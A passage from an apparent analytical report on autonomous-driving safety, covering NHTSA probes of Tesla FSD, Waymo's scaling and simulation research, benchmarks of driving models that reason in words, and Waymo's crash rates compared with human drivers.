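NHTSA included rail crossings in the same investigation. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites an NBC News report that at least six Tesla owners had crashes or near-collisions at or near railway tracks while using FSD. In Ohio, a car drove through a lowered crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train. Nearly a year after the NBC report, a driver said a Tesla running version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). This is only the driver's account, but it suggests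 newer software hadn't fully solved the problem.

Rail crossings show how transfer can go wrong. At an ordinary American junction, a flashing red light means stop, then go when the way is clear, but at a rail crossing, flashing red lights mean that a train is coming and drivers should stay where they are. A network that applied the junction rule at a crossing could stop correctly and then drive onto the tracks. A human driver who knows that trains can't swerve or stop quickly has a good reason to keep waiting. There is no evidence that FSD made this particular mistake.

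### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a separate investigation into poor visibility in October 2024. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall request. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility. FSD includes software that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

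Tesla began updating the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

More training data can't recover what a camera failed to record. If glare makes an empty road and a stopped lorry look identical, the network has to treat them the same way, however many examples it has seen. Training can still teach it to recognize the glare and slow down. A dazzled driver who saw the lorry a moment earlier can remember that it's there, and software can do the same if it keeps track of the lorry.

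Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA still didn't know in March 2026 which cars had it. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for details in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and for the distances at which its cameras detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asked for all records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show what the document concludes.

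NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and red lights are common too, so we can't learn much from these investigations about how FSD handles rare situations. They do show that a vast fleet doesn't guarantee good performance even in common ones. Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall by the end of November 2026.

### When nobody is supervising

FSD depends on its driver to catch mistakes, which is difficult for someone who has stopped paying attention. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash may not have involved it. Sleeping drivers are a concern beyond this crash. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action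 over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas.

Even official crash data can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on new filings to NHTSA. The filings grouped FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for keeping a car in its lane, so these deaths can't be counted as FSD failures.

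Supervision also makes it hard to judge how well the software would drive alone. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them. The cars would then have a serious incident once every million miles, but the same software without drivers would have one every 10,000 miles. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving, but a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the data analysis behind this claim weak and misleading.

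Tesla's driverless service therefore has to be judged on its own record, and so far there is little evidence. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial use in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, but the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns whether Tesla properly certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, not how well it drives.

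In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition to decide whether to investigate allegations that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes.

### How much scale helps

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo measured how driving software improves with scale. They trained 84 networks of different sizes on 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, step by step, much as a language model predicts the next word.

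The best prediction error for a given amount of computing, *C*, closely followed

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *L*∞.

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as computing increases. *L*∞ is the floor that the error approaches.

The researchers also found that the best way to use ten times as much computing is to make the network about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples. The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and needed far more examples for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is routine, so a network needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common behaviour.

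Better predictions don't always lead to better driving, so the researchers also let the networks drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver in the original recording. The number of failures fell with more training, but the fitted curve again had a floor.

More computing can prevent only some failures. Suppose a car fails in 130 of 1,000 test scenes, no amount of computing would prevent 30 of those failures, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the number of other failures. With 1,000 times as much computing, the car would still fail in about 43 scenes.

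The floor in the Waymo study may not be permanent. The researchers think it may result from the limited amount of data, overlap between training examples, and the basic description of each scene that the networks received. That description included the map, the traffic lights, and each road user's position, direction, speed and size, but no camera images. An officer with a raised hand would therefore be described in much the same way as one with both arms down. More recordings of this kind couldn't teach a network what the gesture means, but camera images might.

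The study also found some evidence of transfer. Networks trained only on the movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's cars could predict the Waymo car's own path reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were about as useful as two to three miles of recordings that included the Waymo car's own driving. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the networks weren't tested on unfamiliar streets or sensors.

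The researchers chose varied and interesting scenes for the simulator test, but they didn't report whether failures fell as fast in rare scenes as in common ones. They cite Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2024 that including more rare scenarios in the training data brought significant gains, so the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

### Adding rewards to imitation

An earlier Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), focused on the hardest scenes. It started from a weakness of networks that only copy human drivers. If such a network drifts too close to a row of parked cars, it may fail to recover, because good drivers rarely get into that position and the recordings contain few examples. The recordings also don't indicate that hitting a parked car is much worse than driving a little slowly.

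The researchers therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to get a higher score. Their simulated car lost points when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The training goal was to maximize

expected score + *λ* × (log-probability of the human driver's actions),

where *λ* sets how much weight imitation gets. Where the recordings include plenty of similar scenes, the network learns from both parts. Where they include very few, it learns mostly from the score.

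The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second scenes. The researchers identified difficult scenes by training a classifier to predict where an existing Waymo planning system would have a collision or near miss. They used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, which is harder to measure.

In the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (hitting something or leaving the road) than imitation alone. The imitation-only network did considerably worse when trained only on the hardest scenes than when trained on a broader set, while the combined method still performed well. Reinforcement learning alone also had more failures than the combined method, and its cars swerved and accelerated abruptly.

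This is good evidence that a network can learn from consequences when it has few examples to copy, but more than half of the failures remained. The other road users in the test only replayed their recorded movements. This made the test easier than real traffic because the simulated car couldn't confuse them, but also harder because they couldn't make room for it.

The scoring also would not have penalised many of the failures seen on real roads. A car would lose no points for driving past a stopped school bus as long as it kept its distance. It would also lose none for entering a flooded road, or an empty lane closed off by cones, if the map still showed the road as drivable. Imitation could discourage this behaviour if the recordings included enough examples of people handling these situations. Engineers could also add penalties, but only for dangers they already knew about.

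### How the Waymo World Model generates a scene

Developers can also simulate scenes that their cars have never recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates realistic environments a user can move through.

Genie 3 was first trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. A model can learn from such videos how things usually look and move, including things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. This is how Genie 3 can generate a scene with an elephant on a city street.

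Waymo then trained the model further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. For the elephant, the model has to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points that matches the animal's shape and distance in the images. Without lidar readings, the simulation would provide only part of the sensor data that Waymo's software uses to interpret a scene.

Engineers can change the simulated car's actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. The model then generates what the sensors would have detected on the new path. Engineers can also change the layout by moving lanes, switching traffic signals or adding road users. They can use text to request snow, darkness or an entirely new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected there.

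### What a simulated flood or elephant can teach

One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The San Antonio accident happened two months later. Waymo didn't say in its announcement whether its cars had trained on simulated floods, so the accident isn't evidence that such training fails.

Engineers can use simulated floods to help train the software to recognize water in different light and to turn round. They can also test whether the car stops early enough, without putting a real car at risk. In San Antonio, the car had detected water that might be too deep but only slowed down. A simulation could have exposed that response if engineers had counted entering the water as a failure.

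Teaching a car to judge water depth from simulated floods is much harder. Videos rarely show how deep the water is, so the model may generate a flood that looks convincing but has no consistent depth. The simulated car may make it through only because cars in the training videos often did. A network trained in such a simulation could learn that deep water is safe.

The lidar readings could be wrong too. General videos don't include lidar, so the model presumably has to learn how water reflects laser pulses from Waymo's own recordings, which probably contain few floods. Engineers could reduce these errors by setting the water's depth themselves and using physics equations to calculate when the car would float. They would then be supplying knowledge the world model hadn't reliably learned.

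Very few cars will ever meet an elephant, but simulating one can test whether a car gives plenty of room to a large animal that its software has never encountered. If the car does, it may also cope with an escaped horse. The elephant's reaction to the car is harder to simulate accurately, because the simulation's model would need to have learned it from videos of elephants near traffic.

Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that situations which require reasoning about human behaviour are trickier than strange objects. He said general vision software does a pretty good job with oddities such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Many of Waymo's failures fit this view, since they involved buses, cones and police officers, which its software should recognise easily.

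### Choosing what to simulate

Someone also has to decide which scenes to generate. An elephant is easier to think of than a school bus that seems about to move while a waiting car appears to be in its way. Engineers might have found that fault without imagining the exact conflict, by running many ordinary school bus scenes after each software change. But simulating one car's sensor data wouldn't have revealed the queue for remote assistance during the San Francisco power outage.

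Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system called Meteor that searches millions of hours of driving data for recurring mistakes. In one example, Meteor finds that the driving software misses some small objects on the road and suggests that they are too low or blend in with the surface. It then looks for similar scenes to test this explanation. If those scenes support it, a second system, Genario, generates new versions of them with different objects, lighting and weather.

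This could help with transfer, because it trains the driving software on a shared cause of many failures. People also don't have to think of each scene in advance. But Meteor needs examples, and Mobileye says it doesn't search for "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they essentially never recur. If much of the danger comes from such combinations, the driving software still has to handle them without specific training.

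Both companies have an interest in presenting simulation as a solution, and their announcements give no measurements of how much it improved driving on real roads. Waymo's announcement consists of demonstrations and the claim that simulation prepares its cars for rare events. The two Waymo studies include measurements, but both tested driving in simulators.

A better test would compare two versions of the same software, one trained with simulated floods and one without, on real floods that neither was trained on. It could begin with recordings, to check whether each version recognizes the danger and plans to stop in time. Such a test is difficult because driving data contains few real floods, which is also why developers simulate them.

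## Tests of driving models that reason in words

Engineers can simulate only the dangers that they or their software have identified. A vision-language-action model might handle some dangers they have missed, because it was trained on text and images that include many descriptions of floods, roadworks and police officers. If this knowledge transfers to driving, the model could respond sensibly to a worker waving a flag even if its driving data never included one. A teenager similarly brings knowledge from outside driving to the first lesson.

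A car needs a path measured in metres, but a network can produce a correct sentence about a flood without producing a path that avoids it.

### From a picture to a path

Suppose a car is approaching roadworks that close the right-hand side of its lane. The model receives camera images, the car's positions over the past four seconds, and an instruction such as "drive straight on". It first produces text describing the scene and the car's next move, which is to slow down and steer slightly left because part of the lane is closed.

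The model then outputs a path of 25 points, one for each fifth of a second over the next five seconds. If the car keeps a steady speed of 10 metres per second, the points are 2 metres apart. They get closer together if it slows down, and shift to the left if it steers left. Researchers can therefore check whether the path matches the text.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model's text gives a sensible plan for a partly closed lane, but its path goes straight ahead at the same speed. Anyone who read only the text would conclude that the model could handle the roadworks.

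### Rare scenes from German roads

The example comes from KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It includes accidents, road closures, snow and a climate protest. It also includes night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, which are common on the road but scarce in nuScenes, a dataset that researchers often use to train and test driving models. Many of these scenes are edge cases in Koopman's sense, even though drivers encounter them often.

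Wagner and colleagues score each path by comparing it with three reference paths for the same scene. One is the path an expert driver took. The others might show the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed, a different manoeuvre from the one in the instruction, or a crash. A path that closely matches a reference gets that reference's score:

| Closest reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
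| Right manoeuvre, wrong speed | 7 |
| Reasonable driving that doesn't follow the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A looser match to one of the top three references scores less. For example, a path that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5. Jerky or winding paths can lose up to two points.

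The researchers tested seven driving models on 400 of the recordings, without training any of them on the dataset first. UniAD and DMAD are end-to-end models that don't reason in words, and Epona is a world model that also plans a path. The other four produce reasons:

| Model | Reasons in words | Mean score | Median score | Mean distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m |
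| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. Three of the four did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both UniAD and DMAD. None did well. Even Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, the score given to a path that resembles none of the references. A mean of about 4 could come from a mixture of excellent paths and crashes, so it doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the typical path was safe but didn't follow the instruction.

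The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. UniAD's developers trained it on nuScenes, where cars go no faster than about 60 km/h, so the motorway scenes were outside its training data. The models differ in size and in how much driving data their developers used.

Better evidence of transfer comes from three general-purpose models that had no special training in driving. They received only the front camera's image, while the driving models received images from all round the car. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 3.57. All three were still far from driving well, but they did better than UniAD and DMAD, which suggests that knowledge from text and images can help somewhat with driving.

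### Paths that don't match the stated reasons

To compare text with paths, Wagner and colleagues divided each five-second plan into its first three seconds and last two. Each part has one steering action and one speed action, such as "steer slightly to the left" or "decelerate strongly". They used a small language model to classify the actions in the text and simple geometry to classify those in the path.

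All four actions matched in at most 50% of scenes, and for one model in only 3%. Requiring all four to match is a strict test, though. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions, and if those matches were independent, all four would match in only about 10% of scenes, compared with the actual 14%. Some mismatches may also reflect differences in wording. At high speed, a path counts as steering if it ends more than 20 centimetres to one side of a straight line, so a model that described following a gentle bend as going straight could fail the test.

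The researchers then examined whether the text or the path was better. They converted the actions in the text into a new path, using a simple model of how a car moves, and scored that path too. In a separate experiment, they removed the reasoning altogether:

| Model | All four actions matched | Score of original path | Score of path built from the text | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
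| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |

Following the text improved the scores of eight of the ten models tested, including all three general-purpose ones. This supports the researchers' view that these models often produce a reasonable plan and then fail to turn it into a path. But some of the improvement may come from the conversion, because the researchers had tuned it on other recordings from the same dataset and the models had no such training. The conversion also loses a lot of detail, since even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 when converted this way.

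The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. Their original paths were better than the ones built from their text, and their paths were slightly better still without any reasoning. In another test, the researchers made the models' choice of words so random that the text became gibberish. The quality of the paths fell much less than the match between text and path. The reasons Alpamayo 2 produces while driving therefore don't explain why it did better than UniAD in this study.

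This also matters for crash investigations. Wagner and colleagues argue that the text is more trustworthy for auditing a model than people tend to assume, because it often describes a better action than the one the car takes. But an investigator needs to know why the car acted as it did. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace each wrong prediction to the label the software had given Elaine Herzberg. A fluent explanation that had little influence on the car's path would be much less useful.

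### Waymo's scores from human raters

Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving covers situations much closer to the company's own failures, including flooded roads, construction detours, and people in uniform directing traffic. To find them, Waymo searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs with automatic rules and an AI model. The search selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which gives the 0.03% figure reported in *WOD-E2E*. That figure combines all the kinds of situations in the dataset, so any one kind is rarer still.

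For each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them out of 10. They usually deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path that stays close enough to a rated path gets the same score. At ordinary road speeds, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five.

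Outside those limits, the score falls quickly. If *s* is the rated path's score and *d* is the model's distance from that path divided by the limit (using whichever direction is worse), the model gets

*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1).

If a model's path is 1.2 metres to one side of a perfect path after three seconds, *d* is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. If the same path is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 at that point, and the average of the two scores is about 8.2.

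No path scores below 4. The scoring can therefore miss the difference that is most important to measure in a flood, because a model that drove into deep water could get the same score as one that stopped too early if both were far from the rated paths.

The results from Waymo's 2025 challenge were close together:

| Method | Main approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Reasons in words | 7.986 |
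| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Reasons in words | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Reasons in words | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |

A diffusion model refines random noise into a path without producing any reasons. The two diffusion models did better than AutoVLA and about as well as HMVLM, so a model could score well without reasoning in words, and such reasoning didn't guarantee a good score. Poutine's developers trained it with the raters' score as its reward, which *WOD-E2E* identifies as the main reason it gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did. Poutine's lead is therefore weaker evidence that it understood the scenes better.

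The raters gave some of their best paths only 6, so a model that matched the best path in every scene would still average less than 10. To see how Poutine compares with a human driver, we would need to compare its score of 7.986 with a person's score on the same scenes, rather than with 10.

### Training on reasons with nuReasoning

Both of those benchmarks mix up the effect of reasoning with differences in data and design. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated them better. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Motional, assembled 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from cities including Boston and Las Vegas. A clip qualified only if something unusual made the car change what it was doing, for example by braking or changing lanes.

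AI tools drafted three kinds of annotation for the clips. Spatial annotations record where things are and how they are moving. Decision annotations give the reasons for what the car did, and counterfactual annotations label other actions it could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. For example, if the car slowed for a worker in the road, the annotations might give the worker's distance and the reason the car slowed, and label keeping the same speed as unsafe. Human experts reviewed the decision and counterfactual annotations.

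The researchers first asked general-purpose models questions about the clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about geometry and 55% of those about driving decisions. But when it had to give an object's coordinates, it was close enough only 2.4% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 52% on coordinates after training on nuReasoning, up from 0.3%. Even then, it almost never predicted another road user's movement over five seconds with an average error of less than a metre. Knowledge from the internet seems to help a model recognize what is happening, but it doesn't provide the measurements a car needs.

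The planning experiment is more informative. Huang and colleagues built a model called nuVLA and trained several versions on the same clips, changing only which annotations they used. They scored the planned paths with

*N* × *D* × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver),

where *N* falls if the car causes a collision and *D* falls if it leaves the drivable area. Because these two terms multiply everything else, a smooth path into a wall gets no credit for being smooth. On a scale of 0 to 100, the versions scored:

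| Annotations used in training | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.98 |
| Spatial | 70.64 |
| Decision | 70.91 |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.04 |
| All three | 73.09 |

None of these versions produced reasons while driving, so the annotations improved the network during training. This is fairly good evidence that explanations can help a model learn more from the same recordings. But spatial annotations alone helped almost as much as annotations of decisions did, so much of the gain may come from learning where things are, which people don't usually call reasoning.

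Producing reasons while driving didn't help. A version that generated reasons and then used them to plan scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the version trained only on decisions. It also took 1.7 seconds to produce each plan instead of 0.2. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds and less than 3 metres in 0.2.

Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower than UniAD this time, 50.45 against 55.65. The researchers had trained only UniAD on nuReasoning. The two were about equally good at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Alpamayo lost most of its points for driving less like the human drivers in the recordings. The result still shows how much a model's ranking can depend on whether it has trained on similar roads.

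### Why a recorded clip isn't a drive

All these scores come from recordings. The model plans a path, a program scores it, and the test moves on to the next clip. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't respond to the car. In closed-loop testing, which uses an actual drive or a simulation that reacts, each action changes what happens next.

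Tests on separate clips can miss small errors that build up over a drive. Suppose a model steers 5 centimetres too far left every half second. This would hardly affect its score in any one clip, and the next clip would begin with the car back where a human driver had put it. On the road, the car would be 2 metres off course after 20 seconds unless the model corrected itself, which these tests don't check.

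Short clips can also miss mistakes that come later. When Waymo's cars passed school buses in 2025, they had often stopped first. They could have scored full marks on a five-second test that began as the bus put out its stop arm. The car that collided with another vehicle in May 2026 had obeyed the police officer's signal at first, and moved off only after losing sight of the officer.

Researchers have compared some of these scores with reactive simulations. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their scores and those from a driving simulator, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Waymo tested its raters' scores by making a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. According to *WOD-E2E*, the raters' best path matched the simulation's in 82% of cases, while the path closest to the recorded one matched it in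 only 51%. These checks show that the scores are better than a simple measure of distance. But the car's path in Waymo's test was fixed in advance, so no model had to respond to the results of its own driving.

### Waymo's fast and slow models

Waymo uses a language-based model in its driving system, but not to control the car directly. Waymo says that such models are good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control, and that they don't judge space well enough on their own. The nuReasoning results support both points.

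Waymo therefore pairs a fast component that locates everything around the car with a slow, Gemini-based component for rare scenes. The slow component might, for example, interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. A third component uses the results from both for prediction and planning.

In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". The fast component can respond without waiting for a description of the scene. The slow component has more time to deal with a flooded road further ahead.

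Waymo also trains very large versions of these models and uses them to teach smaller ones, because the large ones can't run quickly enough in a car. Waymo says this preserves the large models' superior performance, but doesn't report how well the smaller ones handle rare scenes.

Tesla and the British company Wayve prefer a single network, which they consider simpler and easier to improve with more data. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Understanding AI suggests that the companies exaggerate their differences. Waymo trains its components together, much as its rivals train a single network, and Wayve's own diagrams include a separate "safety expert" subsystem.

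Waymo described its paired design in December 2025, and its cars still drove into a flood, closed lanes and a traffic break in 2026. So a language-based component doesn't guarantee that a car will act on what a scene means. We don't know what this component produced in any of those incidents. It may have misread the scene, responded too late, or given a correct warning to which the planning component gave too little weight. The last possibility would resemble the school bus fault, where the software recognized the bus but gave another rule more weight.

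### Is reasoning more important than data?

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that self-driving cars need robust reasoning, not more data, to handle rare situations. They reason that nobody can record or simulate every situation in advance, and that networks that match patterns fail when a situation doesn't resemble their training data. A system that reasons could instead apply general knowledge, for example by slowing down near a parked lorry because someone might be behind it.

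The first point is right, and the arithmetic of the long tail supports it. But in one of the survey's main examples, an officer signals a car to stop at a green light, and the system works out that officers outrank traffic lights. This example is weaker than it looks, because engineers could simply program that ranking. The harder problems in Waymo's incidents were remembering the officer's signal after a vehicle blocked the view, and recognizing that a patrol car was weaving to order traffic to stay back.

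Yu and colleagues also acknowledge serious obstacles. Reasoning takes time, and a plan that makes sense in words may be physically impossible, such as a sharp turn on an icy road. They don't claim that perception is solved either.

The experiments only partly support the survey's claim. In nuReasoning, annotations about decisions improved planning without any extra driving, as we would expect if reasoning matters. But those annotations are also data, and they are expensive because experts had to check them. The recordings mattered too. When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the score of their best model fell from 73.09 to 68.12. They point out that the limit also reduced the total amount of training, so the loss of variety may not explain the whole drop.

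Models that reason in words may also gain more from extra driving data. According to *WOD-E2E*, adding data from other sources clearly helped the language-based models in Waymo's challenge, but the diffusion models only slightly. The researchers suspect that reasoning in words lets a model learn principles that hold across cameras and cities. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the models differed in other ways.

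A language-based model's general knowledge also comes from data, most of which isn't about driving, so the contrast between reasoning and data is misleading. To test directly whether this knowledge transfers to driving, researchers could remove every scene with a flagger from the driving data, then measure how the model responds to flaggers in a reactive simulation. If it stopped for the flag and waited for permission to go, it would have learned that from something other than the driving data.

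## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of the failures described so far involved Waymo's cars, but the company's crash record is the strongest evidence that driverless cars are not more dangerous than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles and been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, including crashes that other people caused. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same cities, so its cars had 82% fewer.

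### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo also gives the number of injury crashes of each type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
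| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Knock-on crash after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals are a rough calculation from Waymo's counts. They treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 58. That is 95% fewer, with an uncertainty interval of 85% to 99%. Waymo counts such a crash only once a police report confirms how serious it was, so its count may rise. If the count doubled, the reduction would still be about 90%.

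Nearly half of the overall reduction in injury crashes comes from junctions, where people often crash because they look the wrong way, drive too fast or run a red light. Waymo's cars are less prone to these errors because they monitor the road continuously and Waymo designs them to follow the speed limit. They have much less control over the driver behind, which helps explain why rear-end crashes fell the least.

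### How Waymo estimates the human figures

A team at Waymo developed the method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They calculated human crash rates from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets.

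The method counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record resembles the per-vehicle rate, because the company counts only its own miles. Comparing it with the per-crash rate would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

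Waymo also raises the human benchmark because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Dividing by 0.68 increases the benchmark by 47%. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human benchmark.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. The study is a preprint that hasn't yet completed peer review.

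Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 270% higher. Its crash rate in Austin was also slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

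The two studies differ most over San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. The adjustment for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the higher benchmark but only about 50% below the lower one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes slight injuries that nobody would report. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often is strong, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark.

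Both studies also rely on Waymo's published mileage and its own crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that companies' crash descriptions can leave out important facts. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag went off, the description didn't mention the airbag, and the crash seemed too minor to report to the police. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by checking a separate entry for airbags, but they could still have underestimated other crashes.

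Empty cars complicate the comparison too, because they have nobody inside to injure. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles and 28% of those involving driverless cars. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This shows that empty cars can't account for most of the reduction.

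Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for old cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models, which have more safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. But no one has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

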